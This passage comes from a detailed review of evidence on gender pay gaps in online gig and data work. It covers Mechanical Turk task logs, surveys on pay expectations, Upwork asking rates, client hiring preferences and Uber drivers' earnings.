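| Batch tasks | −0.180 (p = 0.027) | −0.094 (p = 0.138) |
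| One-off tasks | −0.026 (p = 0.312) | −0.022 (p = 0.363) |
| All tasks except those that overlap in time | −0.122 (p = 0.100) | −0.036 (p = 0.522) |
| Workers with children | −0.342 (p = 0.005) | −0.196 (p = 0.049) |
| Workers without children | −0.097 (p = 0.301) | 0.006 (p = 0.924) |

The gender pay gap appears larger among parents than among other workers, but the difference is significant only at around the 10 per cent level. Among people without children, women earned about 9 per cent less than men before any controls, though the sample was too small to distinguish this gap from zero. Working patterns also leave a good deal of the gap among parents unexplained, since mothers earned about 18 per cent less than fathers even after Adams-Prassl allowed for breaks and sessions.

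### How well the explanation holds up

Inferring gender from names is a minor problem. Only 25 of the workers who answered the survey gave a gender different from the one Adams-Prassl had inferred, and the results hardly changed when she dropped them or used the survey answers instead. Such errors also tend to make a gap look smaller than it is, because they count some men as women and vice versa.

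It is harder to know whether plug-in users resembled other workers. They chose to install the plug-in, and it mainly suited less experienced people, since those with the technical skill could write their own software to do most of the same things. Women made up 52 per cent of the users whose gender Adams-Prassl could infer, close to their share in surveys of the platform. This suggests women were as likely as men to install it, but the women and men who did so may not have been typical. If the fastest workers on the site were mostly men with their own software, the gap measured from the logs would be too small.

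If a worker leaves a task open to see to a child, the time away is logged as working time. If a 10-cent task takes two minutes of work and she is away for another three, her logged pay is $1.20 an hour, although she earned $3 an hour for the time she worked. The controls for working patterns cannot correct this, because they cover breaks between tasks, not pauses within them. Adams-Prassl points out that a typical task took two minutes, which left little room for a long pause. But even a short pause matters in a task that brief, because women's and men's average times differed by only 18 seconds.

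Some workers also accepted several tasks at once to reserve them, so the clocks on those tasks ran at the same time. When Adams-Prassl excluded tasks that overlapped in time, about 15 per cent of the total, the gap in hourly pay narrowed from 16 to 11 per cent and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Working patterns then accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap, leaving under 4 per cent unexplained. The gap is therefore smaller in the tasks with the most reliable times, but interruptions explain a larger share of it.

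Faster work may also be worse. The wage formula doesn't account for rejected tasks, so a man who rushed and lost some of his rewards would look better paid than he was. Adams-Prassl had no direct measure of quality in the logs, so she compared the length of the answers women and men typed in the survey. She found no significant difference, but length is a weak test of quality.

Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues (2023) revised the study for publication in *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market*. Adams-Prassl's new co-authors included Kristy Milland of Turker Nation. The main estimates are the same, but the wording is more careful. The revised text correctly describes the remaining gap as insignificant, and calls the gap among parents "larger" where the 2021 version had "significantly larger". It acknowledges that some results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, but argues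 that together they form a consistent pattern. It also adds that a difference in care or effort should have produced a gap in one-off tasks too. The Review of Economics and Statistics published the final version, *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labor Market* by Adams, Hara and colleagues, in 2025.

Lost rhythm would explain why the gap appears in batches and among parents, and why the same person slows down after a break. Other explanations fit only some of these findings. There is good evidence that interruptions lowered women's hourly pay on this platform, but how much of the gap they caused is much less certain.

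The study does not show that Mechanical Turk made women worse off relative to men than other work would have. Adams-Prassl had no data on what the same people earned elsewhere or would have earned on the site for the same tasks at an hourly rate.

### Evidence from other surveys

Abigail Adams and Janine Berg had already connected interruptions with pay in *When Home Affects Pay* (2017), which used a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. As Abendroth summarises it, workers with more fragmented working patterns took longer over tasks and earned less, and family responsibilities explained much of the gap between women and men. Adams and Berg found no significant difference in how many tasks women and men had completed. One respondent valued being able to help her disabled husband whenever he needed her, and another liked being able to stop a task if the baby started coughing.

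Survey respondents had to remember how long they worked and what they earned, while the plug-in recorded exact task times but missed everything that happened away from the site. Both methods point to interruptions, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. However, they cover the same platform in roughly the same period, and Adams worked on both, so the logs are not an independent replication.

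In late 2018, Abendroth surveyed 178 workers on a German microtask platform, where they tagged pictures and sorted data, and 176 on a marketplace platform for writing and translation. She calculated hourly pay by dividing workers' reported monthly pay by their reported hours. On the microtask platform, she found no significant difference in hourly pay between mothers, fathers, and women and men without children. Mothers there also tended to complete more tasks per hour, the opposite of what Adams-Prassl found.

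This is a real conflict, but the sample was small. The estimated gap between mothers and fathers was 4 per cent, and the margin of error includes gaps as large as the one Adams-Prassl found among American parents. The survey also filled up within three and a half hours of being posted on the microtask platform, so mothers who worked in short bursts were probably more likely to miss it than people who were online for long stretches.

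On the writing and translation platform, fathers earned considerably more per hour than everyone else. Mothers earned 35 per cent less than fathers, but men without children earned 34 per cent less, so motherhood can't be the main explanation. Fathers had been on the platform longest and worked slightly faster. Abendroth had expected interruptions to matter more in writing and translation than in microtasks, because microtasks are so short. But on Mechanical Turk, the gap appeared in the shortest and most repetitive tasks.

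More recent research on interruptions relies less on measured time. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* suggests that women's other responsibilities may explain part of the pay gap on crowd work platforms, but it has no logs to test this. Workers on Toloka, the data work platform in that study, tended to see it as neutral between women and men. They could be right about the rules and still miss a gap in hourly pay, because workers on a piece rate all see the same reward for a task but can't see how long others take to earn it.

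*Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (2025) followed 105 Upwork freelancers over time and introduced the idea of a "platform-mediated motherhood penalty". It studied freelance careers, so it does not show how much pay data labelers lose when they are interrupted.

The Mechanical Turk logs end in 2017, before demand moved towards expert AI training. Interruptions may slow that work less, because writing a model answer offers less of the rhythm that comes from repeating one small task hundreds of times. But someone who breaks off halfway through may have to reread long guidelines and pick up a complicated argument again. Interruptions could therefore lower hourly pay by more or less than they did on Mechanical Turk.

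A vendor that pays by the hour bears the cost of slow work itself, at least at first. A woman who needs 70 minutes for a task that takes a man 60 would earn the same hourly rate as he does. But she could still lose paid hours or later projects under review rules like Mercor's. Paying by the hour could therefore narrow the gap in hourly pay but widen the gap in how much work women and men get.

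## Whether women choose lower-paid tasks

Women on Mechanical Turk could earn less per hour because they worked more slowly, or because they took tasks that paid less for the time. Adams-Prassl found evidence only of slower work, but a larger study of the same platform in the same years found evidence of both. In the larger study, the advertised hourly pay for the tasks women completed was about 6 per cent lower than for the tasks men completed, which accounted for roughly a quarter of the gap in actual hourly earnings. It is still unclear why women ended up with those tasks.

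### The CloudResearch records

*The persistence of pay inequality* (Litman, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) analysed nearly 5 million tasks that 12,312 women and 9,959 men completed between January 2016 and June 2017. The records came from CloudResearch, whose software helps academics run studies on Mechanical Turk, so most of the tasks were surveys and experiments, not data work. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, according to Columbia Mailman School's *The Gender Pay Gap Persists in the Gig Economy*.

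CloudResearch had workers' demographic information from earlier studies, but requesters could not see workers' gender. Litman and colleagues excluded tasks open to only one gender and follow-up studies whose requesters might already know which workers were women. They counted only work that requesters had paid for.

Each task showed workers a reward and an expected length, which together give its advertised hourly pay. A $1 survey with an expected length of 12 minutes has an advertised pay of $5 an hour. A worker who finishes it in 10 minutes earns $6 an hour.

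### Splitting up the pay gap

Actual pay averaged $5.70 an hour, and women earned 60 cents less than men. Litman and colleagues give this as 10.5 per cent of the overall average. As a share of men's pay, it is about 10 per cent. They then adjusted the gap in two steps:

- Comparing tasks with the same advertised pay reduced the gap to 46 cents, so they attribute 14 cents to women's choice of tasks.
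- Adjusting also for age, race, marital status, number of children, experience, kind of task and how early each worker accepted it reduced the gap to 32 cents.

The paper attributes the remaining 32 cents of the 60-cent gap to women working more slowly. It gives this share as 56.6 per cent, although 32 out of 60 is 53 per cent.

Litman and colleagues could not measure speed directly, because workers could hold several tasks in a queue and the recorded times included the waiting. They inferred it from the part of the pay gap that other factors did not explain. This is reasonable, since for a given advertised rate, actual hourly pay depends on how long the worker takes compared with the expected length. But a worker can beat the expected length either by working fast or by picking tasks that take less time than requesters expected, so some of the 32 cents may come from task choice.

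Advertised pay was 28 cents an hour lower for women's tasks than for men's, but adjusting for it removed only 14 cents from the gap in actual pay. This implies that an extra dollar of advertised pay brought workers only about 50 cents more in actual pay. One likely reason is that requesters make rough guesses about how long a task will take. If they overestimate, the task looks worse paid than it is, so a woman who takes it may lose nothing.

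### The gap in advertised pay

Advertised pay does not depend on how fast anyone works, so it is the better evidence on choice of tasks. The 28-cent gap (95 per cent confidence interval 25 to 31 cents) is 5.8 per cent of average advertised pay. Adjusting for workers' characteristics and the kind of task reduced it to 21 cents. The table gives unadjusted figures for some of the groups that Litman and colleagues compared.

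| Workers | Men's advertised hourly pay | Women's advertised hourly pay | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $4.87 | $4.59 | 28 cents |
| No children | $4.94 | $4.68 | 26 cents |
| One or two children | $4.74 | $4.53 | 21 cents |
| Three or more children | $4.67 | $4.49 | 18 cents |
| Never married | $4.97 | $4.66 | 30 cents |
| Married | $4.74 | $4.57 | 16 cents |
| Aged 18 to 29 | $4.95 | $4.63 | 31 cents |
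| Aged 50 to 59 | $4.65 | $4.51 | 14 cents |

A preference for badly paid kinds of study does not explain why women earned less. Litman and colleagues sorted tasks into clusters by the words in their titles, and women and men did each kind in nearly equal proportions. Within every cluster, the advertised pay was lower for the tasks women did, by 11 to 36 cents. The gap also appeared at every task length, every hour of the day and every day of the week. However, title words are a crude guide to the type of work. "Short survey" and "short study" ended up in different clusters, though the work was probably much the same, and a single cluster could contain both requesters who paid well and requesters who paid badly.

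Parents of both genders took lower-paid tasks than people without children, but the gap between women and men was widest among the childless. Motherhood is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The evidence that childless women are worse affected is weak, though, because the gap differed significantly only by age and marital status, not by number of children.

Some of the paper's published figures are inconsistent. For workers over 60, it lists a gap of 13 cents against women, but the averages beside it are 13 cents higher for women, and the confidence interval includes zero. The claim that the gap appeared in every subgroup is therefore too strong. The overall average of $4.88 is also higher than both the men's and the women's averages, which is impossible if all three cover the same tasks. These inconsistencies are not enough to explain away a gap that appears in nearly every other comparison.

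### Lower pay expectations

A reservation wage is the lowest pay at which a person will accept work. Litman and colleagues suggested that women on Mechanical Turk had lower reservation wages because other jobs had taught them to expect less. They had no data on this in 2020, so members of the team ran a follow-up study.

In *Pay Justice in a Newly Developing Economy*, Rosen, Litman and colleagues asked 11,308 workers for the lowest hourly wage they would accept in a hypothetical full-time job, then tracked their earnings on the platform over the following weeks, across about 6 million tasks. Litman told The Lily, a news site for women, that women gave figures 10 to 15 per cent below men's, whatever their age or family status.

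Rosen and colleagues tested three linked claims: that women earn less in conventional jobs, that people who earn less there state a lower minimum pay, and that people with a lower minimum earn less on the platform. They conclude that pay expectations cause part of the platform's gap. The abstract of their preprint, *New job economies and old pay gaps* (2021), states only that these expectations appear to come from unequal pay elsewhere.

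Asking workers about their minimum pay before measuring their earnings helps to establish which came first. But the workers were already doing microtasks, so their past earnings on the platform may have influenced their answers. Poor health or a lack of free time could also lower all three measures (pay in a conventional job, stated minimum pay and platform earnings) without one causing the next. And the minimum someone would accept for a full-time job is a loose guide to whether they will do a ten-minute survey for 80 cents.

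Rosen and colleagues also write that women's choice of lower-paid tasks was the main explanation for the gap in the 2020 study, but that study attributed only 14 cents of the 60-cent gap to it.

Laboratory experiments give the idea firmer support. In *Gender Differences in Reservation Wages in Search Experiments*, McGee and McGee (2023) point out that reservation wages in surveys may be "cheap talk", because people can name a figure and then accept less without consequence. They made the figures binding. In one experiment, participants had a one in four chance each round of receiving an offer between 1 and 10 units of play money, which the researchers later converted into real pay. Participants set a minimum beforehand. The computer accepted the first offer that met it, and the participant then earned that amount in every remaining round.

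Across two such experiments, women set minimums 14 to 18 per cent below men's. The women faced the same odds as men, had no reason to expect discrimination and had no children to look after in the laboratory. Early in the search, women who were not averse to risk set their minimums too low to maximise their expected earnings. McGee and McGee did not find the same mistake among men. But settling early reduced earnings much more in the experiments than on Mechanical Turk, where a worker who accepted a poor task could choose again a few minutes later.

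The household income data in the 2020 study fit this explanation poorly. Women with household incomes under $20,000 took tasks advertised at $4.67 an hour on average, while those with $100,000 or more took tasks advertised at $4.47. Men showed the same pattern. One would expect the opposite, because people in richer households can more easily turn down bad pay. People who needed the money may have searched harder, in which case search effort matters as well as the minimum pay a person will accept.

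There is also little sign that women care less about pay than men do. In Adams-Prassl's survey, 61 per cent of women and 57 per cent of men said that the reward was extremely important when choosing tasks, but the difference was not significant.

Women may also accept lower pay to avoid being monitored. In *Gender Wage Gap in Online Gig Economy*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2018) offered Mechanical Turk workers a choice between two hourly jobs, only one of which involved monitoring. They varied the pay for the monitored job at random, from $2 less than the other job to $5 more. Women were willing to give up more pay than men to avoid monitoring. The CloudResearch records contain no comparable data, so this explanation can't be tested on the 28-cent gap. Monitoring may matter more in newer AI training work, where Mercor, for instance, requires monitoring software.

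### Experience and slower access to good tasks

Workers with more experience took better-paid tasks, and men had more experience. Workers who had already completed more than 1,000 tasks did 43 per cent of the tasks done by men and 33 per cent of those done by women. (The paper calls these shares of workers, but the counts show that they are shares of tasks.) Experience explains little of the gap, though. If women had had men's mix of experience, their average advertised pay would have been only about 4 cents higher.

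The gap was 27 cents among people with up to 100 earlier tasks and 18 cents among those with more than 1,000. Women may have learned to find better tasks, or those who kept finding poor ones may have given up.

Alternatively, women may have wanted the well-paid tasks but reached them too late. Such tasks were scarce. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* found that the average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more work, and the median worker earned only about $2 an hour. A well-paid survey with 200 places could fill up while a woman was making lunch for her child. She would then take a lower-paid task, which would look like a preference in the records.

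Litman and colleagues tried to account for the possibility that women get to tasks later than men by adjusting for the order in which workers accepted each task. But the records include only people who got a place, so a woman who arrived after a survey had filled does not appear in them. Slower access could therefore still contribute to the pay gap. However, if interruptions by children were the main cause of slower access, the gap should have been wider among parents, and it was not.

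Liang and colleagues studied IT jobs posted in 2013 and 2014 on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where people bid for jobs. They reconstructed the list of jobs that each worker could have bid for, and found that women bid later than men and chose jobs with lower budgets. Women earned 18.6 per cent less per hour than men, and the researchers estimate that later bidding could account for about 41 per cent of that gap. Clients could see workers' photographs, so the result may not apply to platforms where workers are anonymous.

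Women doing data work in Egypt appear to look for new tasks at least as often as men. In *Data Work in Egypt*, 51 per cent of women checked for new work more than once a day, compared with 38 per cent of men. Women earned an average of $49 over three months and men $54, but women worked fewer hours a week, 11.5 against 12.7. Dividing average earnings by average hours gives about 33 cents an hour for both. The survey included only 152 women and did not compare the advertised pay of women's and men's tasks.

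### Why the two Mechanical Turk studies disagree

| | Adams-Prassl | Litman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015 to 2017 | January 2016 to June 2017 |
| Workers | 1,805 users of a browser plug-in | 22,271 users of CloudResearch tasks |
| Tasks | 1.6 million, 98% in repetitive batches | 4.9 million, mostly research studies |
| Time used to calculate pay | From accepting a task to submitting it | Expected length for advertised pay, estimated completion time for actual pay |
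| Women's actual hourly pay | About 20% lower | About 10% lower |
| Choice of tasks | No significant difference in reward or type | Advertised hourly pay 5.8% lower |

Much of the disagreement about choice comes from what each team measured. Adams-Prassl compared the reward per task, not the reward for the time a task was likely to take, so a 10-cent task that takes one minute counts the same as one that takes three. Her estimate is also imprecise. Women's average reward was 0.6 cents lower than men's, or about 5.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 25 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher, which is compatible with both the gap in the CloudResearch records and no gap.

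One-off tasks, many of them surveys, are the closest match to the CloudResearch studies. For these tasks, Adams-Prassl estimated a small pay gap, with a 95 per cent interval from women earning about 7 per cent less than men to 2 per cent more. That interval includes a gap of 5.8 per cent.

The one-off estimate also compares tasks with the same reward, which can hide the difference that Litman and colleagues found. Suppose women and men all do ten-minute surveys, but women accept ones that pay 80 cents while men accept only ones that pay a dollar. Women would earn 20 per cent less per hour, but adjusting for reward would remove the whole gap.

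Adams-Prassl's result for childless workers conflicts even less with the CloudResearch data. The interval around her 9 per cent gap runs from 24 per cent less for women to 9 per cent more. Litman and colleagues found a gap in advertised pay of about 5 per cent among childless workers, which is well within that interval.

The samples may also have differed in how much workers knew about pay. Adams-Prassl's plug-in showed workers the hourly pay. If some women chose low-paid tasks because they misjudged that pay, the plug-in would have helped them avoid this, and the gender gap in task choice would have been smaller among its users.

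The two studies are harder to reconcile on speed. If interruptions are the main cause of women's slower work, women should be about as fast as men in surveys. But Litman and colleagues still found a gap of 32 cents, or 5.6 per cent of average pay, in mostly research tasks, and attributed it to speed. Adams-Prassl's data are better for studying speed because they include task times, although queued tasks distort those too. The CloudResearch records are better for studying choice of tasks because they are far larger and include the expected length. Women probably did take slightly worse-paid research tasks, but there is no good evidence on whether they did the same in data labelling.

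### Data that would settle the question

To separate choice from access, researchers would need a record of every task each worker could see when choosing one, including its pay, expected length and remaining places. Women picking lower-paid tasks than men from the same list would be evidence of choice, but if women were shown lower-paid tasks to begin with, the cause would be access. Comparing the time women and men spent actively working on the same task would isolate differences in speed.

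The records should also include time spent searching for tasks, which neither study counts in hourly pay. A woman who takes the first acceptable task may earn less while working but spend less time searching. Her pay over the whole session could match that of a man who searches longer for better-paid tasks.

Researchers could test reservation wages by offering the same task at randomly chosen rewards and recording who turns it down. In a second experiment, they could reserve half the places in well-paid studies for women, which Litman and colleagues recommend as a way to narrow the gap. If women filled those places as readily as men filled theirs and the gap in advertised pay closed, slow access would be the more likely cause. Mechanical Turk has closed, so both experiments would have to run on another platform.

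## Asking rates and hiring where clients can see gender

On Mechanical Turk, requesters set the price and did not know who was doing the work. On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork, workers set their own asking rates, and clients can see their names and faces. Women there ask for and earn less per hour than men. Overall, clients seem at least as willing to hire women as men, though possibly not for software development and other jobs associated with men. Almost all of this evidence covers freelancing in general, of which data work is only a small part.

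### From profile to review

Gender can affect a freelancer's income at every step from creating a profile to receiving a review. The table is based on the kind of marketplace that Teutloff, Stenzhorn and Kässi (2025) describe in *Skills, Job Application Strategies, and the Gender Wage Gap*, where clients post jobs and freelancers apply.

| Step | What happens | How gender can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
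| Profile | The freelancer posts a first name, skills, education and past work, and usually a photograph | Clients can infer gender, and women may list fewer of their skills |
| Asking rate | The freelancer posts an hourly rate | Women may ask for less |
| Search ranking | The site ranks freelancers when a client searches | A ranking that uses reviews or clicks can reproduce clients' bias |
| Bid | The freelancer chooses jobs and bids a price for each | Women and men may choose different jobs or bid differently |
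| Hiring | The client compares applicants and hires one of them, or nobody | The client may favour women or men |
| Review | The client rates the work, and later clients see the rating | Biased reviews can harm a freelancer's later ranking and hiring |

American freelancers in Teutloff and colleagues' data sent about 60 applications for each job they won. Despite this intense competition, freelancers have some freedom over their prices. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, estimate that freelancers' pay is well above their costs, because searching is laborious for clients and freelancers are not interchangeable. A woman who asks for less than a client would have paid may therefore be giving up significant income.

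### How much less women ask for

For *Women (Still) Ask For Less*, Foong, Vincent and colleagues (2018) collected the Upwork profiles of 48,019 American freelancers in December 2017. They inferred gender from first names and classified 48.8 per cent as women. The median woman asked for $26 an hour, 74 per cent of the median man's $35.

Part of this gap comes from differences in the kinds of work women and men sell. Women outnumbered men in writing, translation, administrative support and customer service, which had the lowest median rates of the site's 12 categories. Men outnumbered women in the best-paid categories, such as engineering and software development.

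To compare similar people, Foong and colleagues estimated how likely each freelancer was to be a woman, given their job category, education, experience and record on Upwork. They sorted freelancers into five groups by that likelihood and compared women's and men's rates within each. Men asked for $46.08 an hour on average, and similar women asked for $6.28 less, a gap of 13.6 per cent. Before adjustment, the gap in average rates was 23 per cent, so the measured characteristics explain about two-fifths of that gap.

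Excluding a few very high asking rates, most of them men's, reduced the adjusted gap to 8.8 per cent. Better data might have narrowed it further, because the researchers could not measure age reliably and their categories were broad enough to include both low-priced and high-priced work.

### Why the World Bank figure is lower

In their World Bank analysis of about 19,000 profiles, Singhal and Nigatu report that women asked for about 10 per cent less than men, after adjustment for region, type of task, agency membership and record on the platform. This figure is not directly comparable with the 26 per cent gap on Upwork, which is the raw difference between the medians. The table compares the two studies on the same measures.

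| | Foong and colleagues | Singhal and Nigatu |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers covered | United States, 2017 | 159 countries and territories, 2023 |
| Median asking rates | Women $26, men $35 | Women $20, men $25 |
| Raw gap between medians | 26% | 20% |
| Adjusted gap | 13.6%, or 8.8% without the highest rates | About 10% |
| Adjusted gap in North America | 13.6% (United States only) | About 13% |

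For North America, the two adjusted gaps are almost the same, so geography probably explains much of the remaining difference. Women's median rate in the World Bank sample ranged from $10 in East Asia and the Pacific to $50 in North America. Women were scarcest in South Asia, where rates are low, so the many men there pulled down men's worldwide average. When Singhal and Nigatu adjusted for region and type of task, the gap in average rates grew from about 9 to 11 per cent.

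Singhal and Nigatu sampled each category of work about equally, so a small category counted as much as a large one. They adjusted for achievement tags, which the platform awards for success and recent earnings, but not for education or years of work.

The gap in asking rates varied widely by type of work. Women selling AI services asked for about 17 per cent less than men from the same region with the same agency status and achievement tags. The gap was 19 per cent in legal work, and small and not statistically significant in writing and translation. The AI category is the closest to the AI industry, but selling AI skills to clients is different work from labelling data for developers.

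### From asking rates to earnings

Freelancers may never earn the rate they ask for. Only 9,747 of the freelancers in the Upwork study, about one in five, had logged any hourly work on the site. Among them, the median woman had worked 49 hours and the median man 33. Foong and colleagues multiplied each person's hours by their posted rate and estimated that the median woman had earned $1,387 and the median man $1,278, a difference that was not significant. Women appear to have made up for lower rates by working longer. These estimates are rough because they leave out fixed-price jobs and assume that clients paid the posted rate.

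Teutloff and colleagues had records of what clients actually paid. Their data cover 45,107 hourly projects that 23,425 American freelancers completed between 2015 and 2021 on a large platform they do not name. Men earned $42.16 an hour on average and women $30.58, or 27 per cent less. The gap in pay was therefore about as wide as the gap in asking rates on Upwork. (The 39.9 per cent in the paper's abstract appears to express the gap as a share of women's pay, using logarithms, which makes it look larger.)

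Adjusting for education and skills reduced the gap to 12.6 per cent. Adding people's asking rates and the kinds of job they applied for reduced it to 1.8 per cent. In this stepwise calculation, skills and education explain most of the gap. But when the researchers used a method that does not depend on the order of the steps, they attributed about 90 per cent of the explained gap to application behaviour and only 10 per cent to skills. The results differ because people with valuable skills also ask for more. The stepwise calculation counts this overlap as an effect of skills, while the other method counts most of it as an effect of asking rates.

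Explaining pay by asking rates is also somewhat circular, because a freelancer's asking rate is close to being the price of her work. The result shows where the gap arises, but not why women ask for less. The researchers took asking rates from profiles they saved in 2020 and 2022, often after a project had ended, so low pay could have led to low asking rates as well as the reverse. The results were almost the same among newer freelancers, whose profiles had had less time to change.

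### Why women ask for less

Singhal and Nigatu think a lack of confidence is a likely cause. They did not measure confidence, and mainly argued that other explanations were less plausible. They also cite Nina Roussille's finding that the gap between women's and men's salary requests closed when the form was pre-filled with the median for similar candidates. This suggests that some women ask for less because they misjudge what is normal. But information alone may not be enough. According to Foong and colleagues, the job site Hired.com showed people the usual pay range for their work, and women still tended to choose the lower end.

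Women may also charge less to get more work. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, women won a higher share of the jobs they applied for. Their projects averaged 37 hours and men's 29, though the median was about eight hours for both. The same paper cites research by Gomez-Herrera and Mueller-Langer, who attributed a worldwide gap of 16.8 per cent entirely to bidding and also found that women won projects more often. Some women may prefer steady work to a higher rate, and others may have learned that clients turn them down when they ask for as much as men.

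The newest figures come from *The Gig Work Gender Gap* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. It compared the rates posted on Upwork accounts in the United States, not what freelancers were paid, and inferred gender from names with the company's own model. Outsiders can't check the model, and the company does not give the sample size. It found that women and men were equally likely to land a project within 30 days of opening an account. Among freelancers with at least five completed contracts, 42 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women had a perfect rating. But by the time they had finished ten or more jobs, men were asking for about $5 an hour more than women in equivalent roles.

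Revelio Labs' figures do not establish its conclusion that the gap is not a matter of discrimination. If women win as many projects as men while charging less, clients may be willing to hire them equally often only at the lower price. Ruling that out would require data on rejected bids. The company suggests that women may cut their rates after early bids go unanswered, which could be a response to discrimination.

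Freelancers' own accounts give some support to this possibility. For *Platformization of Inequality* (2023), Munoz, Kim and colleagues interviewed 108 American freelancers on Upwork in annual rounds between December 2019 and March 2022. They asked 78 of them how gender, race and other parts of their identity affected their work, and the undervaluing of women's work and unequal treatment by gender were among the main themes. Interviews like these can't show how common such treatment is or how much it lowers women's rates.

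### Whom clients hire

*Hiring Preferences in Online Labor Markets* (Chan and Wang, 2018), a large study of hiring, found that clients favored women overall. If clients had avoided women, women might have had to charge less to get any work. The study used records from a leading platform in 2012 and 2013, which covered 264,875 job postings and more than 5.7 million applicants, according to a research summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2019).

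Chan and Wang compared women and men who applied for the same job with similar bids, ratings and experience. After also adjusting for country, they found that a woman's odds of being hired were about 12 per cent higher than a man's. If a man had a 2 per cent chance, a similar woman had about a 2.2 per cent chance. Lower bids do not explain this advantage, because the comparison accounted for them.

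Women's hiring advantage was largest in administrative support and customer service, where their odds of being hired were at least 40 per cent higher than men's. Female clients favoured women more than male clients did, and clients with a lot of hiring experience on the platform showed no preference. Only women from developing countries benefited.

Chan and Wang's explanation is that clients can judge competence from online ratings but have to guess whether a stranger is honest and easy to work with. Many clients seem to rely on the stereotype that women are more trustworthy and cooperative. In the researchers' tests, trustworthiness, cooperativeness and attractiveness influenced hiring more than competence-related traits did.

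The evidence conflicts for jobs associated with men. *Hiring Biases in Online Labor Markets* (Chan and Wang, 2014) reported that clients preferred men in male-dominated occupations. The 2018 version of the study reported no consistent preference for men in software and web development, although one of its main comparisons put women's odds of being hired about 10 per cent lower than men's. *This Gig Is Not for Women* (Galperin, 2021) found a clearer split on an online freelance marketplace, where clients were less likely to hire women than equally qualified men for jobs such as software development, and more likely to hire them for jobs such as writing and translation.

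Clients can also disadvantage women by hiring nobody. Contexts' *To Hire or Not to Hire?* describes a study of 249,506 clients on an online labour market in 2012. For jobs stereotyped as male, clients were more likely to leave a job unfilled when a larger share of the applicants were women. Chan and Wang would have missed this effect because they compared applicants for the same job, and a job that nobody gets adds nothing to that comparison. The effect may partly reflect women applying more often to jobs with vague or unattractive terms, which clients fill less often anyway. The researchers adjusted for the job offer's characteristics, but probably could not capture all of them.

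When clients prefer women for some jobs, this can raise women's chances of finding work while keeping them in the worst-paid categories. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, administrative support paid about $20 an hour and almost 80 per cent of its workers were women, while IT and networking paid about $56 and fewer than 10 per cent were women. Galperin argues that the penalty in male-typed jobs reinforces itself, because when clients hire fewer women for software work, later clients see fewer women doing it and are more likely to think of it as a man's job.

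### Reviews and search rankings

Reviews could turn one client's bias into a lasting disadvantage, because later clients read them and a site may use them to rank freelancers. In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues looked for such bias in late 2015 on TaskRabbit, where people hire others for errands and household jobs, and Fiverr, where freelancers sell online services such as logo design. They collected about 13,500 profiles and paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge each person's gender and race from the profile photo.

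On TaskRabbit, white women had 10 per cent fewer reviews than white men with similar records, including the number of tasks completed. Women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly. Search rankings did not differ by gender overall, but white women ranked lower than comparable white men, while Black women ranked higher than comparable Black men. This pattern varied by city. Hannák and colleagues suspect that the ranking algorithm picked up bias from customers' behaviour, but they could not see how the algorithm worked.

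Fiverr is closer to online data work, and the results for women there were mixed. Women and men with similar profiles did not differ significantly in number of reviews, though women averaged fewer in six of the nine categories studied. Women had slightly higher ratings, and search rank was unrelated to gender. Reviews differed more by race than by gender. Black freelancers had 38 per cent fewer reviews than white freelancers with similar profiles, and reviews of Black women contained significantly fewer positive adjectives.

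Many people on Fiverr did not show their faces, and the researchers could not establish both gender and race for 56 per cent of profiles. Freelancers who hid their faces did not always get less work. Those with no picture had fewer reviews than others, but those who used a logo or another image without a person had slightly more. Most freelancers on Upwork do not have this option because the platform requires them to use a real photograph.

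### Automated interviews and matching

Researchers know much more about hiring and pay than about the steps that come before them. In *Literature on Inequality and Discrimination in the Gig Economy*, Floor Fiers summarises their scoping review, a survey of what research exists on a subject, which appeared in New Media & Society. It covers 39 studies of online labour markets, which take three approaches:

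- Five studies ask who does and does not take up online work.
- Others describe the people who do it, or ask which of them find jobs and earn money.
- The rest look for bias by clients or algorithms, usually through experiments.

Fiers also sorted the studies by which of 11 stages they measured, from hearing about a platform to receiving pay and reviews. Most measured whether people got hired or paid, and hardly any measured the earlier stages. Few examined the platform's own role, so the studies provide little evidence on whether platforms make inequality worse.

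Data vendors now use AI interviews at one of these little-studied stages. There appears to be no published test of whether AI interviews or project matching on platforms such as Mercor treat women and men differently. Any unequal treatment there may matter more to data workers than asking rates would, because vendors set the pay and decide who gets onto which project.

The nearest comparison is an audit of China's four largest job boards. Economists created pairs of profiles identical except for gender and recorded which jobs the boards' algorithms recommended to each. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 per cent less and called for 0.9 per cent less experience. The gaps were small but followed common stereotypes about women's and men's work. An algorithm can produce such gaps without using gender directly, by learning them from recruiters' past choices.

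An AI interviewer could show larger or smaller gender gaps than a job board, since it can also assess a person's voice and sometimes their face. Researchers could test this by having women and men with matching CVs give the same answers, then comparing who passes, which projects the vendor offers them and at what pay rate. Vendors could also use their own records to compare interview scores with the quality of people's later work. If women did better work than men with the same score, the interview would be underrating women.

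## What studies of drivers and other gig workers show

Uber drivers don't set their rates or bid for work, and Uber's pay formula doesn't include gender. Yet *The gender earnings gap in the gig economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than a million drivers, found that women who drove for Uber in the United States earned about 7 per cent less per hour than men. Driving is very different from labelling data, but some of the causes of this gap also exist in data work.

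### How one formula produced a 7 per cent gap

During the study period, 2015 to 2017, Uber paid drivers for the distance and time of each trip, plus "surge" pay where demand was high. Hourly earnings therefore depended on how many trips a driver fitted into an hour, how long the waits between them were, and how many trips paid extra. In a summary on Uber's website, Cook and colleagues divide the whole gap among three causes:

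- Experience explains a third of it, or about 2.3 percentage points. Drivers earned more as they learned the job, and the average man had more experience.
- Driving speed explains half, or about 3.5 points. Men drove 2.2 per cent faster.
- Location explains the rest, a little over 1 point. Men drove in places with more surge pay and shorter waits. This mostly reflected where drivers lived and, to a lesser extent, safety.

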